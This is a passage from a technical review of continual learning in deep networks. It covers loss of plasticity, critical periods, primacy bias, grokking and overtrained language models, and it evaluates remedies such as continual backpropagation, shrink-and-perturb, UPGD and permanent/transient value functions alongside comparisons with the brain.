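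The tiny gap for logistic regression suggests that the damage comes from the features a network learns in the first round. When a linear model learns by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, each update is a combination of training inputs, so the first round moves the weights only in directions that the full data set also spans. Within the directions spanned by the full data set, only one setting of the weights minimises the error on all the data, and the second round reaches it whatever happened in the first. A linear model can't change its features, but in a deep network the first round also shapes the features that the second round has to work with.

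### Blurred pictures

Early training does more harm when the first images lack something that later ones contain. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) shrank the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. They trained a network first on these blurred images and then for 160 passes on the sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without the blur.

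Timing mattered as well as duration. A blur lasting 40 passes did the most harm around the 30th pass, when the network would normally be improving fast, and had little or no effect if it came much later. Achille and colleagues call this early window a critical period, a term from research on animals.

Networks that first trained on upside-down images or with swapped labels soon recovered, with no lasting damage. Images of pure noise did less harm than blurred ones, even though noise contains no information about the objects.

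The two-weight model shows how training on blurred images first could do lasting harm. Let x₁ be a coarse cue, such as an animal's outline, and x₂ a fine one, such as its fur. The target is 1 for both blurred and sharp images. A blurred image contains only the coarse cue, so its input is (1, 0), and training from zero ends at the weights (1, 0). When training switches to the sharp image, (1, 1), the model already outputs 1, so its error is zero and the second weight never moves. A fresh model that trains only on the sharp image ends at (0.5, 0.5). Both models have zero training error. But if something hides the animal's outline, so that the input is (0, 1), the fresh model outputs 0.5 and the model first trained on the blurred image outputs 0.

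The example exaggerates, since a real network makes some errors when the sharp images arrive. But the example fits the results with noise and upside-down images. A network trained on noise learns no coarse cue that could later make the fine ones unnecessary, and an upside-down image still contains fine detail.

Achille and colleagues looked for this effect inside the network using the Fisher information, the measure EWC uses to decide which weights to protect. In a network trained on sharp images, the most influential connections were in the middle layers. Training on blurred images shifted the influence to the top layer. If the network switched to sharp images early, the influence moved back to the middle layers, but if it switched late, the influence stayed in the top layer. The total Fisher information also rose quickly and then fell during normal training, and the network's sensitivity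 to blur followed nearly the same curve. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the early connections caused the damage.

The critical period appeared in several network designs, with both plain gradient descent and Adam, and it was more damaging in deeper networks. It also appeared with a constant learning rate, though it lasted longer. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similar periods in networks that combine two sources of input, both with a fixed learning rate and with different initial rates. A falling learning rate therefore can't be the whole cause, though the effective step size can shrink even at a constant learning rate if the weights grow.

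### Agents that learn too much from their first experiences

In reinforcement learning, poor early learning also affects what data the agent collects next. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and its networks were updated 100,000 times on them before normal training resumed. After almost a million new data points, the robot still hadn't recovered.

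Engineers often use a milder version of this training, making several updates for every step the agent takes to learn more from limited experience. With nine updates per step, the same robot learned poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave the failing agent's stored experience to a new agent of the same design, the new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

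It is less clear whether the agent had lost the ability to train or to generalise. Nikishin and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, but an agent's rewards don't measure how well its networks fit their training data. In one of their examples, an agent made no progress at balancing a pole even though about 2% of its recorded attempts had reached the goal. Its estimates of future reward had collapsed, which looks more like a failure to train than to generalise. Primacy bias probably includes both kinds of failure.

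The bias also depends heavily on how many updates the agent makes per step. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the agent's layers to new random weights but kept its stored experience. With 32 updates per step, resetting more than doubled the average performance of one method. It brought no major benefit on a simulated running task that the agent already learned reliably. Making fewer updates per step also reduces the bias, but the agent then learns less from each experience.

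### Memorising first, generalising later

A network can memorise its training data long before it generalises, even when the task stays the same. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117. The network trained on a fifth of the 13,689 possible pairs. It typically got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but it could take far longer to get the pairs it had not trained on right, and with some settings it never did.

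In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. In "lazy" training, the hidden features barely change, and the network fits the data by reweighting the features it already has. In "rich" training, the features change. Their two-layer network first fitted the data as well as it could with its initial features. It did not find a solution that generalised until later, when the training loss was already low. The delay depended on how well the initial features suited the task and on how fast the features changed, which they could control by scaling the network's output.

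A warm-started network may get stuck in a similar way, but with unsuitable features from earlier training instead of random weights. One reason is that examples it has memorised barely change its weights. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient on the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives that answer. This is about 0.9 in a fresh network with ten possible answers, but only 0.01 for an example that the network already gets right with 99% confidence. Ash and Adams found that unseen images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones at the start of the second round. If the network can also fit the new images by reweighting its old features, the error disappears before the features have changed much.

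The DeepMind researchers tested this explanation by raising the effective step size. In the arithmetic task, a learning rate of 0.01 changed the features and produced grokking, but a rate of 0.001 did neither. The 0.01 rate worked even after several hundred thousand steps of training at a rate too low for grokking.

They then repeated the warm-start experiment on CIFAR-10, training for 70 passes over 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then for 70 passes over all of them. When they stopped the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, the final test accuracy was the same whichever share of the images the network had started with. Without the limit on the weights, updates of similar size changed the features noticeably less in the second phase, and the network generalised worse.

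This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the step size and saw both the features and the test accuracy change. But larger steps also have other effects, such as moving the network out of sharply curved minima. The second phase was as long as the first, so the experiment doesn't show that the warm start saved any training.

Changing the features isn't enough, since a network can move from one set of poor features to another. When the researchers added normalisation to the arithmetic network, holding the weights at a fixed size stopped it from generalising at all. It recovered only when they also penalised the normalisation layers' scale parameters. In Atari games with few updates per step, repeatedly raising the learning rate gave about the same final scores as lowering it only once. With more updates, the method improved scores in several games but made learning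 unstable in others.

### Features that separate cases too much

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, describe how features can become unsuitable through too much accumulated change, not just too little. They measure how a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers. If a difference of 0.001 becomes 0.1 after ten layers, the average growth rate, called a Lyapunov exponent, is ln(100)/10, or about 0.46 per layer. If the difference shrinks to 0.00001, the exponent is about −0.46.

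Training on a classification task pulls examples of the same class together in the network's internal space and pushes different classes apart. Over many tasks, some regions of this space collapse and others stretch. If a new task's examples fall into a collapsed region, the network can hardly distinguish them, and both training and test accuracy drop. In an overstretched region, small differences between inputs become large. The network can then memorise almost any set of labels, so training accuracy stays high, but an unseen example that differs only slightly from a training example may get a completely different answer.

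According to Wang, Dai and colleagues, collapse is more likely when the internal space has few dimensions, and overstretching is more likely when it has many. They confirmed this in small test networks, and on real data sets they found both problems and mixtures of the two. This makes it harder to recommend larger feature changes as a general cure. A network that still relies on unsuitable old features may need such changes, but they could stretch an overstretched network further.

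### Language models that train for longer

Developers usually train a language model on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised set. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. But after fine-tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

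The saved versions came from a single training run, so they also had different learning rates when they were saved. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, from scratch and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

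A two-layer linear network shows why this can happen. It learns the strongest features of its task first and the weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But if every weight then receives noise of variance γ², the new feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss, where d is the number of inputs. Learning the feature therefore does net harm once

σ < 2dγ²

With ten inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, the threshold is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 1 gains 1 and loses 0.2, so it is worthwhile. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 gains 0.01 and loses 0.02, so it is not. Longer training adds more of these weak features, which later changes can then damage.

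Much of this harm is forgetting, since fine-tuning makes the longer-trained model lose more of what it knew. Springer and colleagues also tested the models on the new tasks, using held-out examples from six fine-tuning data sets and the best learning rate for each model. On two of the six data sets, very long pretraining eventually made the results worse. These scores don't show whether trainability or generalisation got worse. On four of the six, the fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting general text. A smaller learning rate can reduce that damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

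The effect didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, and the effect began in OLMo-1B at around 2,500. Some larger models have come much closer to that level. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. It is still unknown whether tokens per weight is the right way to compare models of different sizes, and the 7-billion-weight models were trained on too little text to test this.

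## Restoring the ability to learn, and what it costs in memory

A network that has lost its ability to learn can regain it by starting again from random weights, but this erases everything it has learned. Most remedies try to restore what made the random weights good for learning, such as their small size and their variety, while changing as little else as possible. Many of the experiments don't measure how much old knowledge survives the repair.

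### Replacing a few units at a time

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients. Training with it normally draws random weights only once, at the start. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation to remedy the loss of learning ability they measured. This method keeps drawing new random weights throughout training, but only for the units that seem least useful.

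The algorithm keeps a running score, or utility, for every hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output on the current example, and the sum is over the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit that outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. If its contribution stays at 1.6, its utility approaches 1.6.

After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

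1. It adds 1 to each unit's age and counts the eligible units, which are those older than a threshold such as 100 updates.
2. It multiplies that count by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it selects the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

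Because its outgoing weights are zero, the new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first. The next gradient step can change only those outgoing weights, and after that the incoming weights start to change too. The age threshold gives the unit time to learn, because otherwise its utility of zero would make it the next unit to be replaced.

With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of 0.0001, the total grows by 0.1 per update, so the algorithm replaces one unit every ten updates. After 10,000 updates it has made 1,000 replacements, though it may have replaced some units several times and others never. In the experiment that added CIFAR-100 categories five at a time, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, or one replacement about every 200 updates. Training ran for about a million updates, which comes to roughly 5,400 replacements in that layer.

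### What happens to a rarely used skill

Suppose some units respond only to questions about inheritance tax. While no such questions arrive, their outputs are zero and their utilities shrink by 1% per update. After 1,000 updates, their utilities are less than a ten-thousandth of what they were, and the algorithm ranks them with units that never did anything useful. If 50 of them have the lowest utilities in a layer that loses one unit every ten updates, they could all be gone 500 updates later. A slower average, with a decay factor of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, would only delay this, because the utilities would fall as far after about 100,000 updates.

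A feature that common skills also use is much safer, because its utility stays high. But even a unit in regular use can have low utility if it is active on only one input in a thousand, no matter how much the right answer depends on it. This is because utility measures the average size of a unit's contribution, not how much the loss would rise without it.

An earlier version of the algorithm also divided the score by the size of the unit's incoming weights, because units with small incoming weights can change what they respond to more quickly. This is reasonable for plasticity, but it lowers the scores of units whose weights grew large through learning. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their utility measure is a heuristic and that they studied how networks keep finding useful information, not how they remember it.

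### Results against plain training

Continual backpropagation works very well on the measure it was designed to improve. The table compares it with plain training, the penalty on large weights, and shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds noise to them.

| Test | Plain training | Penalty on large weights | Shrink-and-perturb | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet pictures, 5,000 tasks | declines | keeps improving | no lasting decline | best, and better on the last task than the first |
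| Scrambled digits, 800 tasks | declines | declines less | almost no decline | no decline |
| CIFAR-100, 20 stages | – | ends 5% below a fresh network | smaller loss | no loss |
| Ant robot, changing friction | fails | mostly keeps learning | – | mostly keeps learning (with a small penalty) |

On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy over all 100 categories was 76.13%. The order in which the categories arrived didn't affect their accuracy, but the old images stayed in the training set, so the experiment didn't test whether the network could remember old categories without them.

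When the friction stayed constant, the ant with continual backpropagation kept improving through all 50 million steps. With only the penalty, the network's weights became so small that the ant couldn't settle on a good way of walking. But Dohare and colleagues always combined continual backpropagation with a slight penalty in these robot experiments, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings.

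A related method resets only dormant units. It scores each unit by dividing the unit's average output by the average for its layer, as *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes. If a typical unit in the layer averages 2 and one unit averages 0.01, that unit scores 0.005, and the method resets it if the score is below a threshold. Resetting a unit that is dead on every possible input loses nothing the network has learned. But researchers measure dormancy on current data, where a unit that serves an old skill can look just as dead.

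### Pulling every weight back

Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced to improve warm starts, changes every weight a little instead of replacing whole units. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, write its step-by-step version as

w ← (1 − αλ)w − α(g + ξ)

where g is the gradient, α the step size, λ the strength of the shrinking and ξ random noise. Their best settings, both for scrambled digits and for handwritten characters with reshuffled labels, had αλ = 0.00001. At that rate, a weight that no current example supports halves in about 69,000 examples. The labels changed every 2,500 examples, so a skill that stopped appearing would lose half its weight after about 28 tasks, even without interference from new learning. The method also needs careful tuning. On the scrambled digits, Dohare and colleagues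 found that too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, while too little had no effect.

Another remedy, known as L2 Init or regenerative regularisation, pulls the weights towards their initial random values w₀ instead of towards zero:

w ← w − α(g + λ(w − w₀))

Like EWC, L2 Init pulls each weight towards an earlier value, but that value is from before the network had learned anything. In the two-weight model, if later examples don't involve the first weight, L2 Init pulls it from 1 back towards 0 until the model forgets the answer to task A.

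For plasticity alone, this pull towards the start is one of the more reliable remedies. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested many methods on agents that learn only from data produced by their current behaviour. Several methods that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no intervention. A class of "regenerative" methods helped consistently, both in simple grid worlds and in harder video games.

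### Normalising layers and evening out their strengths

Layer normalisation rescales the sums that enter a layer's units so that, for each example, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, say that this protects against both dead units and "zombie units", which are ReLUs whose sums are always positive. A zombie unit passes its sum through unchanged, so it is purely linear. Gradients still flow through it, but a layer full of such units can represent much less.

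"Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks" combines layer normalisation with weight decay, the shrinking part of shrink-and-perturb. It reports that the pair is highly effective on a range of artificial task sequences and also helps agents that play Atari games. The paper compares combining remedies to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, because each remedy has gaps that another can cover.

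The two fit together because of the hardening schedule in scale-invariant layers, where each gradient step lengthens the weight vector and so makes later steps turn it less. Let G be the gradient's size when the vector has length 1. At length r, a step of plain gradient descent adds η²G²/r² to the squared length, and decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), and from then on each step turns the vector by

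ηG/r² = √(2ηλ)

With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the weight vector turns by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, at every step of training. Like the estimator designed for a drifting world, the layer never hardens, but it doesn't settle either. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, 10,000 of them turn the vector by about a radian. Whatever depended on its old direction is then lost unless current data keep restoring it.

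This combination doesn't cover every cause. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output random numbers plus a constant, then trained them on new random numbers. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new numbers, apparently because one direction in their features had come to dominate. Layer normalisation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Large targets of this kind are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent's estimates of future reward grow as it improves.

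Spectral methods aim at this kind of imbalance in the weights. Spectral regularisation adds a penalty that keeps each weight matrix's largest singular value near 1, which limits how far the matrix can stretch an input. Han and colleagues instead reset all the singular values to 1 in one operation whenever new data arrive, by replacing the matrix W with

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This is the closest matrix to W whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If a layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, this matrix multiplies both by 1. The directions stay the same, but the network loses what it had learned about the features' relative importance and has to learn it again.

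FIRE adds less than 1% to training time, and in Han and colleagues' tests on images, text and simulated robots it did better than both plain training and standard resets. But they assume that the network can still train on its old data. They also measure stability by the distance between the new weights and the old ones, which isn't the same as accuracy on old tasks.

### Resetting whole networks in turn

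AltNet, which Maheshwari and colleagues published in December 2025, resets entire networks without letting an untrained one control the agent. One network acts while a second learns from the same stored experience. After a fixed interval, the second network takes over, and the first restarts from random weights and learns in the background until its next turn. With one update per environment step, the networks switch roles every 100,000 steps.

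The researchers tested AltNet on four simulated control tasks, training for a million steps with either one or four updates per step. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve, which is larger when a method learns quickly and performs steadily. AltNet scored about 38% higher on average than soft actor-critic, the standard method it builds on. It scored 12% higher than ordinary periodic resets and 6% higher than an earlier method that resets the members of a group of networks one at a time. It also did nearly as well when its two networks together had no more weights than one ordinary network, so extra capacity doesn't explain the result.

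These experiments each used a single unchanging task, and "stability" meant that performance didn't drop after a reset. The new network can learn only from what is still in the buffer, so if a robot's buffer no longer contains any experience of stairs, a reset erases the robot's ability to climb them.

### Does the renewal have to be random?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that "sustained deep learning requires a random, non-gradient component", but their results support only a weaker claim. The penalty on large weights adds no randomness, yet the ImageNet network trained with it kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty fell short on the scrambled digits. On CIFAR-100, the network lost plasticity even with both the penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales using averages over a batch instead of within each example. Combining normalisation with a weight penalty therefore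 doesn't guarantee that a network will stay plastic, although Lyle and colleagues recommend a different combination from the one tested here.

The digit experiments, in which normalisation eventually made things worse, are weaker evidence against that combination because Dohare and colleagues tested normalisation there without the penalty. The weights kept growing, so the effective step size could keep shrinking.

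FIRE also restores plasticity without drawing new random weights. Elsayed and Mahmood found that slowing changes to useful weights, with no noise or decay, kept the performance of plain gradient descent from declining on scrambled digits.

Gradients and decay still cannot repair some cases. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical forever. Decay shrinks both equally, and FIRE's procedure also treats them alike. Something else has to make them different, though a fixed list of varied weights would do this as well as random numbers. Decay also can't revive the dead unit with weights (−0.3, −0.1), since it moves both weights towards zero without changing their signs. Layer normalisation sometimes can, because the unit's sum affects the mean and variance for its whole layer. Its incoming weights can therefore receive a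 gradient even while its output is zero.

Random renewal therefore works well against certain kinds of damage, but these results don't show that every network needs it. Layer normalisation with decay is a sensible place to start for trainability, though its effect on generalisation is less reliable. In Juliani and Ash's experiments, layer normalisation fixed the decline in training performance, but in one condition the agent did worse on unseen cases than a warm-started agent without it. Adding either a soft form of shrink-and-perturb or regenerative regularisation fixed both problems, and of the two, only shrink-and-perturb adds fresh noise.

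### Trying to keep old skills as well

Most of these experiments measure only new learning. By contrast, research on forgetting often treats plasticity as an afterthought, according to *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026).

Utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD), from Elsayed and Mahmood, aims at both. Its update is

w ← w − α(g + ξ)(1 − U)

where U is a score between 0 and 1 for how useful the weight is. A weight with a score of 1 wouldn't move at all, while one with a score of 0 would get the full gradient step and the full noise. The score comes from an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero:

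−gw + ½hw²

Here h is the loss's curvature along that weight. In the two-weight model after task A, the gradient is zero, the curvature along the first weight is 1 and the weight is 1, so the estimate is ½, which is exact. But the main experiments used only the first term, which is zero here. So UPGD can fail to protect a perfectly learned example, just as EWC can with the empirical Fisher scores.

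The protection is also milder than the formula suggests. UPGD divides each estimate by the largest one in the network and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns 1 into 0.73 and 0 into 0.5. The most useful weight therefore still moves at 27% of full speed, compared with 50% for a weight that makes no difference. The estimates can also fade quickly. In the best settings for the handwritten characters, they shrank by 10% with every example, so less than 1% of an old estimate was left after 50 examples. At that rate, UPGD can protect features in constant use, but a skill absent for a whole task has almost no protection left.

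Elsayed and Mahmood tested UPGD on a million examples, presented one at a time, with none stored and no signal when the task changed. When the pixels were rearranged every 5,000 examples, UPGD kept its accuracy over 200 tasks, while the accuracy of a version of EWC adapted to streams declined. When the labels changed every 2,500 examples but the images stayed the same, UPGD kept improving over 400 tasks. On a version of this label-changing test with 100 object categories, the adapted EWC was also among the best methods, while shrink-and-perturb only held steady at a lower accuracy.

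These are some of the best results for a fixed network without stored data, but they show less about memory than the title of Elsayed and Mahmood's paper suggests. They measure forgetting by whether accuracy on new tasks falls over time. This can show whether the network keeps features that later tasks share, but they never retest the network on an old labelling. *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention* (2025) reports that controlling updates by weight utility makes a network less able to retain old tasks as their number grows. It claims that its design reduces both forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn.

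Studies that do measure accuracy on old tasks tend to use much shorter streams. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) trained networks to recognise gestures from electrical signals in muscles. It measured forgetting on old tasks, and training accuracy on the most recent tasks to detect frozen weights. With replay, accuracy on old tasks fell by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points over a stream of 27 tasks, and by about 2 points over a stream of three. With EWC, it fell by 16 to 29 points, about as much as with no protection. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) examined forgetting and loss of plasticity in language models, but over only three tasks, where it found little loss of plasticity.

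A better test would also measure how quickly the network recovers an old skill. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* proposes doing this by giving the network a few examples of a task before testing it. This would show whether the network can recover a skill from five examples or must learn it again from scratch. However, the paper's training method prepares the network on samples from future tasks, which a system in use doesn't have.

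None of these experiments shows a network of fixed size and storage keeping its accuracy on old tasks while learning new ones as well as a fresh network would, over hundreds of tasks. UPGD comes close when the tasks share features that stay in constant use. Continual backpropagation did both over the 20 stages of CIFAR-100, but by the end its training set held all 45,000 images.

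## Learning at several speeds in brains and machines

A learner with a single step size has to choose between learning new things quickly and retaining old ones for long. A common way around this is to let some parts of the system change quickly and others slowly, and move knowledge from the fast parts to the slow ones. Benna and Fusi's beaker model does this inside a single synapse. The brain also seems to do it on a larger scale, and researchers often cite the brain as proof that the problem can be solved.

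### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995, and Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated it in 2016. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) summarises the theory as follows. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores individual episodes soon after they happen, then replays them during sleep. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns from the replays.

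Suppose a dog bites someone for the first time. If the cortex learned this in one large update, it might overwrite what that person knows about other dogs. The hippocampus stores the episode, so the cortex can learn from it in many small updates, mixed with replays of other experiences. Replay works the same way in a neural network. For example, alternating between tasks A and B brought the two-weight model to a solution for both. The hippocampus can learn quickly because it represents even similar experiences with quite different patterns of activity, and learning about one pattern barely affects another if they don't overlap.

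Two observations fit the theory. People with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides can hardly form new memories of events, but they often remember their distant past. In rats, hippocampal cells that fire together while the animal explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps afterwards. This is good evidence of replay, but it doesn't by itself show that replay moves knowledge into the cortex.

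The brain also has to refresh older knowledge, through replay of older memories or the ordinary repetition of daily life. If the hippocampus replayed only last week's experiences, the cortex would again be learning from a one-sided stream, and small updates would only delay the overwriting.

### Windows that close

Parts of the brain harden early. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives two examples from the first year of life. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost sensitivity to monkey faces. Newborns can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but between six and twelve months they get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at those of others.

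This loss is probably a good trade-off for most children, because the sounds of their native language will hardly change during their lives. It resembles the hardening of the estimator designed for a constant world. The loss becomes a disadvantage if the child later moves abroad and has to learn a language with different sounds.

In the visual cortex of animals, these critical periods open as inhibitory connections mature and close partly because a mesh of molecules forms around some of the neurons. When researchers dissolved this mesh in adult rats, some of the lost plasticity returned. At least part of the hardening therefore comes from protection that can be removed, as if an engineer had switched off EWC's penalty and found that the network could still learn.

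Older adults usually take longer to learn new skills and form memories of events, but their vocabulary and general knowledge decline much less. This pattern alone can't show whether the brain is protecting old knowledge, has degraded, or has less spare capacity.

Adults can still relearn very basic skills, though. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed describes people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Even after decades of relying on one sense to walk, the brain can learn to use another, although this takes far longer than learning a new phone number.

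### What the brain proves

Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, call the human brain the "gold standard" for continual learning. They attribute its success to neuroplasticity, the capacity to change its structure in response to experience. The brain is therefore an imperfect example of a fixed network, since it can change which neurons are connected as well as how strongly.

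Rewiring can store a lot of information. If a neuron could connect to any of 10,000 others nearby, the choice of one partner would carry about 13 bits, nearly as much as a 16-bit weight can hold. An adult brain can rewire without growing, by removing one connection and forming another. An artificial network with a fixed number of connections could do the same, but most networks in the experiments so far changed only their weights.

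The brain also doesn't start from random weights. Dupoux and colleagues treat evolution as a slow outer loop that sets the starting state of each animal's learning systems and of the control system that switches between them. They propose that engineers imitate this with two nested levels of optimisation. A newborn has a head start that a freshly initialised network lacks, so we can't attribute everything the brain does to its learning rule.

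A brain also only has to last about 30,000 days. A learner whose updates shrink too slowly to matter in that time could still harden completely over a million years. Human societies keep learning for much longer than any one person, partly because new people keep being born with highly plastic brains. This is a little like AltNet, where a new network learns from stored experience and then takes over from the old one.

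The brain proves that a physical system of limited size can keep learning for decades and retain much of what it uses. This is strong evidence against any claim that finite hardware must either forget everything or stop learning within a few thousand tasks. But the brain also forgets a great deal, and parts of it become less able to learn. It doesn't show that a network with fixed wiring, random initial weights and one general learning rule could do as well, or that any finite learner could continue forever.

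### Permanent and transient values

In reinforcement learning, an agent often relies on a value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect from a given situation, with later rewards counting for less. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split this estimate into two parts, inspired by complementary learning systems:

V(s) = V_P(s) + V_T(s)

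Here s is the agent's current situation. The permanent part, V_P, changes slowly, and the transient part, V_T, changes fast. Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. If the agent stores its values in a plain table, learning works as follows:

1. After every step, the agent adds αδ to V_T(s), with a large step size α. The permanent part doesn't change.
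2. When the task ends, the agent goes back over the situations it visited and adds a small fraction of V_T(s) to V_P(s).
3. It resets V_T to zero and starts the next task.

For example, a junction might be worth 10 to a delivery robot when a short cut is open and 6 when it is closed, with each equally likely on any day. Over many days, the permanent value settles near the average, 8, and the transient part learns the remaining +2 or −2. Each new day then starts with an error of 2, or a squared error of 4. A single value that fully adapts every day starts with an error of 0 if the short cut is in the same state as the day before and 4 if it has changed. Both cases are equally likely, so the average squared error is 8.

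Anand and Precup prove that the permanent part converges to the average of the tasks' true values, and that no other fixed starting point gives a lower average squared error on a new task. The proof assumes that the values are stored in a table, that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed collection, and that the agent knows when each task ends.

The method is better at keeping what tasks have in common than what is specific to each, because the average can leave out what made a task distinctive. If a goal is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, its permanent value settles near 0. An agent that returns to the first task then has to learn the +1 again. Starting from 0 is easier than unlearning a −1, but the agent hasn't retained the old skill in the usual sense.

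For streams without marked task boundaries, the agent updates the permanent part every k steps and shrinks the transient part by a constant factor instead of resetting it. Anand and Precup tested this version against a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural network that estimates the value of each action. Each part of their agent had half as many weights as the DQN. One test used a two-dimensional world of coloured items whose rewards changed every 150,000 steps, for 2.1 million steps. The other switched at random among three simple arcade games every 500,000 steps, for 3.5 million steps. Over 30 runs, their agent beat the DQN in both tests, by a large margin where the rewards flipped completely.

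It also beat two stronger-looking alternatives. A DQN with a large replay buffer did poorly because its stored experience went out of date. Another DQN had a separate output layer for each task and was given the identity of the current task. Its lower layers kept changing, however, so an unused output layer no longer matched the features it received. The same problem could arise in any design that builds slow parts on top of fast ones.

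### A table for the fast part

The two parts originally used the same kind of features, which weakens the division of labour. If the permanent part can represent every detail of the latest task, it will move towards those details at each update. In a small test from the 2026 paper, the true values consisted of a constant pattern plus one whose strength changed from task to task. The permanent part settled almost immediately when Anand and Precup gave it only the features for the constant pattern, but it kept oscillating when it had both sets of features.

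For larger problems, they use a neural network for the permanent part and a table for the transient one. The table breaks an observation into tokens, such as "tree at position (2, 3)", and hashes them into short codes that determine where to store the value. Similar observations are likely to share a code. If two observations contain 10 distinct tokens between them and share 8, a given hash has an 80% chance of matching. An update changes only the few entries in the matching places, so learning about a forest barely affects what the agent knows about a cave. When a place is full, a new entry replaces the one that has gone unused the longest.

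On a task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, where the best action changed every 100,000 steps, this agent adapted faster than its competitors even though it wasn't told when the changes happened. The earlier design, with neural networks for both parts, didn't learn to act usefully. The table alone also failed because it had too little capacity. The 2023 agents' success therefore depended on the task, and dividing a system into a fast and a slow network isn't enough by itself.

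Adding EWC or continual backpropagation to a standard agent made no difference in this test. Anand and Precup conclude that methods that act on individual weights or units don't necessarily produce fast adaptation. But the stream had only six phases, so the damage that continual backpropagation repairs had little time to build up, and the main score was reward on the current task, which EWC isn't designed to protect.

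The agent was also tested on Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. It reached a score of 15 within 150 million steps, while a leading method needed more than 200 million. This result measures speed of learning more than continual learning, because the agent played 1,024 copies of the game in parallel and its rules stayed the same.

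### A step size for every weight

A designer who separates fast parts from slow ones has to guess in advance which knowledge will last. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, proposed a method that learns this from the data. The method, incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), gives every weight in a linear model its own step size and adjusts each step size by gradient descent.

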